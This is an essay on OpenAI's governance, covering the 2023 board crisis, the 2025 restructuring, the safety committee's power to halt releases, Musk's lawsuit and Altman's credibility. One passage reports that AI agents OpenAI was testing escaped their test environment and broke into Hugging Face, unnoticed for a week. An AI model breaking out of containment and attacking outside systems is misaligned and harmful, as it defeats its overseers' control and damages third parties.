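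Under oath in 2026, she said the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. The directors acted on a pattern of behavior rather than any single event. She had learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Zilis testified for Musk's side, though she had sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal. She also said the whole board had been extremely concerned about not hearing of ChatGPT's release beforehand.

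McCauley described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behavior, and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Local News Matters. She had joined in 2018 thinking that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that depended on executives keeping the board informed. In one case from the New Yorker investigation, an employee asked McCauley as she was leaving a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings.

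"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman testified, and he spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial did not settle who was right. The judge dismissed the case because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Toner and McCauley had an interest in defending their decision to fire Altman, which cost them their seats. But Murati and Zilis, who did not vote to fire him, each independently supported part of what the directors said. It seems likely that the board often lacked information it needed, whatever Altman intended.

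### Altman's own verdict

In March 2024, Altman told Fridman that he wanted a robust governance system, and he raised the November crisis himself. The board "had the legal ability to fire me", he said, but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He said he could defend what he had done, but admitted that it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say, "Hey, the board can just fire me."

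He deserves some credit for this unusually frank admission. He had told an audience that they didn't need to trust him because the board could remove him, then conceded that it could not. He proposed no specific replacement for that safeguard. He repeated that he did not want super-voting shares, and said that governments needed to set rules because no company should be making these decisions.

His main criticism of the old arrangement was that directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He would have preferred a board that answered to everyone, as far as practical. The criticism of the board is fair, but in November he and his supporters had made the directors answer to OpenAI's employees and Microsoft rather than to the world.

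### Was it a failure?

On one view, the check failed. OpenAI had built its structure for exactly this situation, in which directors with no financial interest lose confidence in a powerful chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board has a duty to judge its chief executive, may properly discharge one who is not advancing the mission, and cannot accept incomplete or unreliable information from him. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but his account of directors' duties is conventional. On this view, the board did its job, yet within five days the man it had dismissed was back and three of the four people who had voted against him were gone. Their successors know this, and Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination".

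Others think the check worked as designed and the directors misused it. The directors dismissed the head of a company with hundreds of millions of users after a hurried process, without hearing his side, and could not give their own staff a reason. The employees' letter also accused them of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That claim has some logic, because a charity for the benefit of humanity might rightly prefer no OpenAI to a dangerous one. But directors who make it need to show that the danger is real, and by WilmerHale's account they had not acted over safety. On this view, a more careful board could have removed Altman for good.

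The directors' defenders can reply that a warning would have given Altman time to organize. According to thezvi, Sutskever had collected some seventy pages of messages as evidence, and he sent them to the other directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of what Altman would do. That may justify the board's secrecy before Friday, but not its silence afterward, when Altman already knew and the staff were deciding whom to believe. Still, the board's mistakes don't show that its power to fire him was a sound check, because a chief executive is fairly safe if the board can remove him only when it makes no mistakes.

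A third view is that employees and investors were a legitimate check on the board. Four unelected people could have destroyed a company worth $86 billion, and no shareholder or voter could overrule them. The employees knew OpenAI better than the outside directors did, many had joined because of its mission, and they were nearly unanimous. Fridman made a similar point to Altman, that the board should not be too powerful either, and Altman agreed that a balance of power was good. The founders' argument that no small group should control AGI applies to a board of four as much as to a chief executive, so anyone who accepts it has to take this view seriously.

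But even if the employees and investors were right to resist an unaccountable board, they were not a good substitute for one. They had large financial interests in the outcome, and they had signed agreements in 2019 and later that the mission came before those interests. They also acted without seeing the board's evidence. Their power protected a popular chief executive from his directors, but it would protect the public from him only if he became unpopular with the people whose stock he was making valuable.

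These views are more compatible than the arguments about them suggest. The directors probably handled the dismissal badly, and they answered to too few people. But the board also turned out to be unable to remove OpenAI's chief executive, although Altman had said in June that it could.

### What a removable chief executive would require

A board has to know what is happening before it can judge the chief executive. Toner and McCauley relied on Altman for most of their information, and when they stopped trusting him they had few other sources. A board could employ a few people of its own to check safety reviews and product releases, and let staff report to it without going through executives. OpenAI's hotline is a small step toward this.

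The directors' seats must also not depend on the chief executive's approval. Altman testified that he would return only if the old board left and was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer also pressed him about vetting the new directors with Nadella's approval. Altman told Fridman that the old directors had suggested Summers and that he had suggested Taylor even before the crisis, so neither side picked the board alone. But helping to choose his overseers, and the people who will investigate him, strengthens a chief executive's position. By 2026 Altman ran both the nonprofit and the business it oversees, and when the same lawyer asked whether he would be able to fire himself, he said, "I have no present intent of doing so."

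The directors wanted to act without warning, but fairness required a hearing. A board can partly achieve both by suspending a chief executive while outside investigators look into specific allegations. Suspension would have given employees findings to wait for and the directors time to assemble reasons they could publish.

Most of all, the company has to be able to survive without its chief executive. After his return, Altman told the staff that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". He may have been right about their abilities, but nearly all of the staff had just threatened to leave unless he was reinstated. For a dismissal to last, OpenAI would have needed a successor whom the staff accepted, a share sale that went ahead whoever was in charge, and a contract under which Microsoft kept supplying computing power and agreed not to hire the staff as a group.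 Investors would dislike such terms and would probably want a better price in return, which a company that needs billions of dollars from them every year may find hard to offer.

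## How OpenAI's restructurings changed who controls it

A year after Altman's return, OpenAI set out to renegotiate its terms with investors, and in December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The renegotiation was not intended to make Altman easier to dismiss.

### The plan to free the company

Under the plan, OpenAI's for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own some of the shares and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

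OpenAI (2024) gave money as the main reason for restructuring. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Five years later major companies were investing hundreds of billions, and investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", although it had deliberately designed the structure that way.

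Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the restructuring. He asked who would get which voting rights, and worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). In April 2025 a group of former employees and academics, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that the nonprofit's control over how the company develops AGI was central to that purpose. If they were right, no price for that control would have been fair, because money for hospitals and schools cannot ensure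 that AGI benefits humanity.

The two attorneys general also had legal power over OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California, because both states supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the plan in October 2024, when news of it first came out, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for the review, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

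### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Taylor, the chair, attributed the decision to "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general and to conversations with civic leaders (OpenAI (2025)). Jennings's office described its part as "engagement and prompting". Ten days later, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) presented the nonprofit's continued control as part of the change announced in December, although under the December plan the nonprofit would not have kept control.

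The business would still become a public benefit corporation. Altman told employees that it might eventually need trillions of dollars to serve everyone, and that capped profits no longer made sense now that many companies were building AGI. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days wanted AI to be only in the hands of a few trusted people who could "handle it". In 2015 he had himself proposed that five people decide the hard cases, but he now wanted to put AI in everyone's hands. Letting everyone use AI did not answer the attorneys general's question about who should direct the company.

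The critics thought the reversal was incomplete. Not For Private Gain pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation do not normally have to put its mission first. Unless OpenAI wrote a duty to do so into the new company's certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit would control a business whose directors could trade the mission off against profit. The final agreement met this objection only for decisions about safety and security.

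### Who owns the company and who picks its directors

The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the deal simplified the company's structure and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

After the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company and the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth $500 billion based on the October figures, so it would have to be worth about $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out, or more if OpenAI issues new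 shares.

The Foundation was not the company's largest shareholder, but it controls the company through Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the deal closed, sets out the terms. While the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or weaken the Class N rights. Selling ordinary shares to new investors therefore dilutes the Foundation's financial stake but not its power to appoint directors. The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N stock.

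According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation owns a fraction *f* of the voting shares and opposes a removal, the others need (2/3) / (1 − *f*) of the remaining votes. With the Foundation's 26% stake at closing, they would have needed about 90%, which was impossible without Microsoft. If dilution reduced the Foundation's stake to 20%, they would need about 83%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so shareholders could punish a director by removing them but could not install one of their own.

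### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's control over the company is harder to assess because largely the same people run both. Early in 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. In July two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

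The attorneys general had given the Foundation a year to appoint a second director who served only the Foundation. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. After his appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sat on both boards.

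The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics in October, accepts that his appointment met the condition, though only just. The California text is a little stricter than the report suggests. It refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Moving an existing director would have left one fewer person on both boards and one more serving only the Foundation. OpenAI added a new person instead, so nobody had to leave the company's board.

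### The safety committee and the states' conditions

When the safety committee was formed in May 2024, Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI (2024)). He left the committee that September, when the board gave it wider authority. Under the 2025 agreement, it oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

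When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other questions, they balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects.

Most of the remaining conditions help the states monitor OpenAI. The company must publish an annual report on its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. A majority of its directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in its own right to appoint directors. This gives a state time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change. If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the attorney general can take it to the Superior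 Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

| | Before the recapitalization | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fire the chief executive? | The nonprofit's board, directly | The company's board; the Foundation can replace directors who refuse |
| Whom do directors owe duties to? | The mission came before investors' returns | Foundation directors owe duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public. Company directors put the mission first on safety and security, and balance it against other interests elsewhere |
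| Who can halt a release? | The nonprofit's board | The company's board and management, or the Foundation's safety committee on safety and security grounds |
| Who can enforce the mission? | The attorneys general, through their authority over the nonprofit that ran the business | The attorneys general, through the Foundation and the 2025 agreements; shareholders, to a limited extent |

The change to the first row matters even though the same people sit on both boards. In 2023 the directors dismissed Altman over his candor, not over safety. If the company's directors saw the same evidence today, they would probably have to weigh shareholders' interest in keeping him, because the duty to consider only the mission would not clearly apply to a dismissal over candor. They could meet as the Foundation's board, which puts the mission first, but that board's remedy would be to replace the company's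 directors, who are the same people.

OpenAI also gave up two restrictions on who could control or use AGI, which are not in the table. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Not For Private Gain notes that neither restriction remains. Under the old arrangement, OpenAI could have built AGI and decided not to sell it. The Foundation can now prevent a sale only by using its powers over safety or by replacing the company's directors.

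### Blocking a release

Suppose Altman wants to launch a new model next month. Investors are eager because a rival has just released something better. Several of the Foundation's directors believe the model would help amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks, and they want to stop the launch.

The committee's members have to learn of a danger in time to halt a release. Kolter is in a better position than Toner and McCauley were, because he can attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors. But the company's executives may not know of the danger themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible. The group found no public evidence that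 the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are all part-time directors. It is not public whether anyone had told them about earlier escapes. The agents also did their damage during testing, when there was no release to halt.

The directors' objection must also count as a safety or security issue. An objection that the model could help with cyberattacks surely would. It is less clear whether a worry that the model would put millions of people out of work, or give one government a decisive advantage over others, would count, because OpenAI has not published its definition. If the objection didn't count, the committee would have no clear right to block the launch, and the company's directors could weigh the objection against shareholders' interests.

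If the objection qualifies, the committee can vote to block the launch. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that there had been no pushback. This is good evidence that its power is real, at least when the company is willing to wait. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the chief executive was determined to go ahead, because a delay is much easier to accept than a refusal.

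If Altman went ahead anyway, the Foundation could try to enforce its contract, or California could sue. But a lawsuit could easily take longer than a launch, so it would be quicker for the Foundation to replace the company's directors with people who would stop the release and, if necessary, dismiss him. If this takes an ordinary majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano need four more votes. The other directors all sit on the company's board too, so they would be voting to remove their colleagues and possibly themselves.

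If they had enough votes, they would be in a strong legal position. Shareholders could try to remove the new directors, but only a third of them in a year, and the Foundation would name their replacements. But the 2023 board also had a strong legal position, and the recapitalization does not stop employees from leaving or investors from refusing to fund the company, which still loses money (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

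Halting a release is easier to defend than dismissing a popular chief executive, though. Employees can keep their jobs and fix the model, and the directors can tell them what is wrong with it. The old board could also stop a release, but a standing committee that has already delayed some releases is more likely to do so. In this respect the new arrangement may work better than the one that failed in 2023, even if its formal powers are weaker.

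### The planned stock-market listing

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had filed confidential paperwork for a public share offering. It had not decided when to go ahead and said "it may be a while". By July the likely date was 2027. The same day as the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that they did not want to see "power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Their essay discusses access to AI, a future international body and public oversight, but does not mention the Foundation or its power over the company.

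A listing would not by itself end that power, because the Class N rights do not depend on how many ordinary shares exist. Not For Private Gain identified no amendment to the company's certificate as of September 2026, but asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. It is reasonable to ask this before the shares go on sale, because once pension funds and millions of small investors own them, a director's decision to halt a release could immediately lower the share price.

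The Foundation would lose money too. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its percentage stake may have shrunk since then. Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September, and O'Brien valued the company at $852 billion in June. Together these figures suggest a stake of about 23%, but they are round numbers from different months, so they are only weak evidence of dilution.

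Nearly all of this wealth depends on one company's share price, so a committee that blocks a profitable model also makes the charity it belongs to poorer. The warrant adds to the problem because it rewards the Foundation only if the company grows enormously within a fixed period. Directors may be able to ignore these incentives, and are legally required to when safety is at stake. The old structure also gave the nonprofit a reason to want large profits, but under the new one it can also lose a fortune it already has.

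### Did the nonprofit keep control?

OpenAI argues that the Foundation, which has the same mission as the company, still chooses every company director and "can replace directors at any time". It defends the overlapping boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The defense of overlap has some merit, because people who sit on both boards routinely hear about the business, which the outside directors of 2023 did not. OpenAI also has a signed agreement with California, which the old board did not have.

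Critics reply that a board cannot supervise itself. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment. At the trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The second description is odd because the nonprofit can halt the company's releases, but Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may not mean much.

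The critics also argue that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, their power to appoint its board through the Class N stock mainly protects them from its shareholders. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defense against a takeover by Musk, and that companies often use such rights to "entrench the power of founders". Altman has no super-voting shares, but he sits on a board that holds something similar, which would serve him almost as well if his fellow directors reliably sided with him.

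The shared mission means little unless somebody can enforce it, since the leading AI companies all purport to "benefit humanity", as Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. After the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general sued both the Foundation and the company, alleging that they knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. The case could therefore restrain OpenAI without testing whether the conditions of 2025 restrain it.

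The critics are right that the nonprofit has lost a good deal since 2019, above all the priority its mission had on matters other than safety. But it kept much more than it would have under OpenAI's December 2024 proposal. Whether it uses the powers it kept depends mostly on nine people who also direct the company. Christiano wrote when he joined the board that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). One such result would be a Foundation board with a majority of directors who don't sit on the company's board, so that it could overrule the company without their colleagues' votes. That would take six of the eleven directors. OpenAI has appointed two such directors, the number the attorneys general asked for.

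## Whether OpenAI's pledges can still be believed

Christiano's standard of externally verifiable behavior works well for promises too. To judge whether a promise is a credible commitment, one that others have good reason to believe, it helps to ask whether the speaker can undo it alone, whether an outsider can see a breach, and whether anyone can enforce it. A landlord who promises in conversation not to raise the rent can change his mind the next day, though his tenant will notice. If he puts the promise in a lease, he needs the tenant's consent to change it, and a court can enforce it. But if he promises to have the boiler inspected every year, the tenant may never find out whether he did, even if the lease requires it.

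People can put some trust in a promise that passes all three tests, even if the person making it is dishonest. If it fails them, they have only that person's character to rely on, which is why lawyers and journalists spent so much of 2026 examining Altman's character.

### The pledges about control

Altman's oldest pledge is that no one person should have total control of AGI. He cannot formally give himself that control, because the Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and he has only one vote on that board. California's attorney general would also get notice if the Foundation planned to reduce its right to appoint them. Effective control is much harder to see, because a chief executive could gain it over several years without changing any document, as loyal colleagues took the senior jobs and critics left. The closest thing to an enforceable rule against this is the requirement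 that most of the company's directors be independent, but the company's own board decides who counts as independent.

The second pledge is that the board can fire the chief executive. Altman cannot repeal the directors' legal power to do so, but in November 2023 he, the employees and Microsoft together made that power unusable. Outsiders did not learn that this was possible until the board tried to fire him. Nobody can enforce this pledge either, since a court would be very unlikely to order directors to dismiss someone they wanted to keep.

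The pledge to keep the nonprofit in charge does best on the tests, mainly because of the third. OpenAI's investors and employees had all signed agreements that put the mission first, yet in December 2024 the company proposed ending the nonprofit's control anyway. The attorneys general had the legal power to object, and OpenAI gave way. California can now sue if OpenAI breaks the 2025 agreement. Outsiders could see the Foundation give up its special shares, but they would struggle to tell if the company's directors gave profit a little more weight each year, which the agreement allows except on safety and security.

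### Altman's equity

Altman offered his statements about his equity as a reason to trust him, but they were descriptions rather than promises. In 2023 he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. In September 2024, after reports that the restructuring would make him very rich, he told employees that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity" stake, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reported that in February 2026 he still had no equity and earned about $76,000 a year, while his 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in stock-based compensation.

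In court that May, Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which had invested in the company. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Altman's lawyers responded in a brief that Molo had made "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. One witness said the interest had been on OpenAI's website "for as long as I can remember", Rude Vulture reports. The same witness testified that the directors learned that Altman owned an investment fund only after D'Angelo started asking about it.

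Most people who heard "no equity" would have concluded that Altman would not gain if OpenAI became more valuable. On that reading, his answer to the Senate was misleading, even if his interest was small and he held no shares in his own name.

Altman has much more money in companies that do business with OpenAI. He owns about a third of Helion, a start-up that hopes to supply fusion power to OpenAI and Microsoft. Court disclosures valued his stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire. He also has stakes in the payments company Stripe and the chip start-up Cerebras, which both deal with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of decisions where appropriate. He left Helion's board in March 2026.

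Altman can reduce the conflict of interest by staying out of a decision, but the employees who negotiate with Helion still know that he owns part of it. A contract that raised Helion's value by a tenth would make him about $165 million richer. His lack of equity in OpenAI may make his incentives worse here, because he gains when OpenAI pays Helion a high price and has no OpenAI shares that would reward him for a low one.

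Outsiders will be able to check more of this if OpenAI goes ahead with its stock-market listing. Before selling shares, it will have to disclose how much of the company its directors and top executives own, and its significant dealings with businesses in which they have a material interest. The board could still grant Altman shares later. He told employees that there were no plans for a giant stake, but that did not commit him to refusing one.

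### The evidence on his candor

Molo named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Sutskever said he had collected evidence of a pattern of deception (Quartz, 2026) and had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal (Bloomberg). His testimony is harder to weigh than the others' because he signed the letter demanding Altman's return three days after voting to remove him. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or decided that OpenAI's collapse would be worse than Altman's return.

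When Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so" and then, according to Quartz, changed his answer to yes. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." He disagreed with the four witnesses, blamed miscommunication and called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

The judge stopped Molo when he tried to raise the New Yorker investigation that Farrow and Marantz had published a month earlier, so the jury did not hear about it. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, who interviewed them about the 16,000-word article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", credited them with a cohesive narrative "with receipts" (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). NonZero Newsletter said the article had "tons of anonymous attestations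 to Altman's duplicitousness". Both descriptions are fair, and the documented evidence should be treated differently from the anonymous claims.

The documents include memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei compiled while they worked at OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Both men wrote the memos before they founded their own AI companies, so commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for their complaints. A memo is strong evidence of what its writer believed at the time, but weaker evidence that the writer was right, unless it reproduces the messages in dispute.

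Other parts of the article rest on named sources, such as Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on the resignation pact. But the accusation that Altman lied about who had heard the outside review's findings came from one unnamed person. That person may be well informed and have good reason to fear retaliation, but readers cannot judge the person's motives. A large number of anonymous sources doesn't settle much either, because people in a close-knit company hear one another's stories and may be repeating the same few incidents.

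Altman called the New Yorker article "incendiary" in a blog post he wrote after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He said he was proud of refusing Musk unilateral control, but not of "being conflict-averse" or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He also repeated that no small group of companies should control AI, The Decoder reports.

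Aversion to conflict is a kinder explanation than dishonesty, and may be the right one. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* observes that Altman "excels at reassuring you that he is on your side." Someone who hates conflict may tell each colleague what they hope to hear, and when the colleagues compare notes, they will conclude that he lied to at least one of them. The distinction matters for judging Altman's character, but it makes little difference to anyone relying on his pledges, because he will probably also reassure the next person who wants something incompatible.

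### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide whether OpenAI had broken a legally binding promise. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charity that accepts money for a specific purpose may have a legal duty to use it for that purpose. Musk had given about $38 million, and he said he did so on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

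Musk also alleged that OpenAI's leaders had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure and award damages to the charity. Reports put the sum at $134 billion or $150 billion. According to AP, OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have unilateral control. Its lawyers also argued that his donations had no conditions attached.

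On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors answered only questions about timing, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so they did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had violated it. The trial lawyer Ray Seilie told Axios that the case never settled its central question of how far a nonprofit may reorganize itself after making promises to its donors and the public (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*).

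OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in 2019, yet Musk complained that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could hide the looting for long enough, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict is troubling because a charity can change openly, in several steps that each look defensible, and a donor who gives it the benefit of the doubt may find that the deadline to sue has passed. A donor's lawsuit is therefore an unreliable way to enforce a founding promise. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not bind them.

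Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and his lawyers were preparing the appeal on May 26 (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). His chances look poor, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported this one. Even a successful appeal would probably lead to another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI broke its word. In July he won an order that could lead the court to consider his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims concern competition, so they would not settle the charitable question either.

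### Insincerity, changed beliefs and inability

A person who fails to keep a promise may never have meant it, may have changed their mind, or may have been unable to do what they said. The best proof of insincerity would be a private document from the time of the promise showing that the speaker planned to do something else. The private record on one-person control is fairly favorable to Altman. Even in their harsh email of 2017, Sutskever and Brockman credited him with resisting Musk's long-term control. The episode shows that he held this position before he had a public reputation to protect, but it does not prove that he acted on principle, because he wanted the top job himself.

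A change of belief better explains what happened to the nonprofit. Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, when OpenAI needed hundreds of millions and later billions. Molo pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit," according to The Mendocino Voice. He was comparing donations with the paper value of the Foundation's shares, which OpenAI could not spend on computers. Still, OpenAI almost certainly needed investors, because $3 billion is less than a quarter of what Microsoft alone had invested by 2023, and few charities raise money as well as Stanford.

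The need for investors can explain why OpenAI created a for-profit arm and later lifted the limits on profit. It explains the 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control less well, since OpenAI dropped that part of the plan and its valuation still rose from $500 billion to $852 billion. The company deserves some credit for giving way, even under pressure, and in OpenAI (2026) its lawyers could truthfully tell the court that it had adopted "a substantially different form of recapitalization". But people ask for promises because they fear that the other person's plans will change, and a promise that lasts only until its maker has a good reason to drop it is closer to a statement of what the maker expects to do.

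OpenAI is also right that Musk sought control himself and was willing to accept a for-profit company if he ran it. This is a strong reply to Musk, but it does little to answer the public's complaint, because the charity existed to benefit humanity and the public never asked for majority ownership.

In June 2023, Altman gave an assurance that the board could fire him. The most charitable explanation for its failure is that he was unable to keep it. He may well have believed it, since the directors had the legal power and nobody had tested it. But he helped make that power unusable by fighting his dismissal and refusing to return without a new board. He could have kept his word by staying away, though that would have hurt him somewhat and might have done OpenAI great harm.

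### What polls can show

Verasight, in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), and Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, polled Americans about Altman himself. TechSpot describes a CNBC poll of young adults about nine technology leaders. YouGov (2026) and NBC News, whose poll Fortune (2026) reported, asked about AI in general. Axios (2026) publishes an annual ranking of companies' reputations, and The Harris Poll (2026) explains how it conducts the survey behind it.

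| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | April 21–23, 2026; 2,000 US adults | "How favorable or unfavorable is your opinion of each of the following technology executives?" | Altman: 18% favorable, 28% unfavorable, 24% neither, 31% not familiar with him |
| Tech Oversight Project | Published January 2026; about 1,800 people | "What is your overall opinion of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman?" | 26% favorable, 30% unfavorable, 44% don't know or no opinion |
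| CNBC, in TechSpot | Reported after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026; ages 18–34 | Whether they trust each leader to act responsibly on AI | 31% trust Altman; 35% trust Nadella, the highest figure |
| YouGov | February 13–16, 2026; Americans | How much they trust AI | 35% at least a fair amount, 58% not much or not at all |
| NBC News, in Fortune | February 27–March 3, 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Whether their view of AI is positive or negative | 26% positive, 46% negative |
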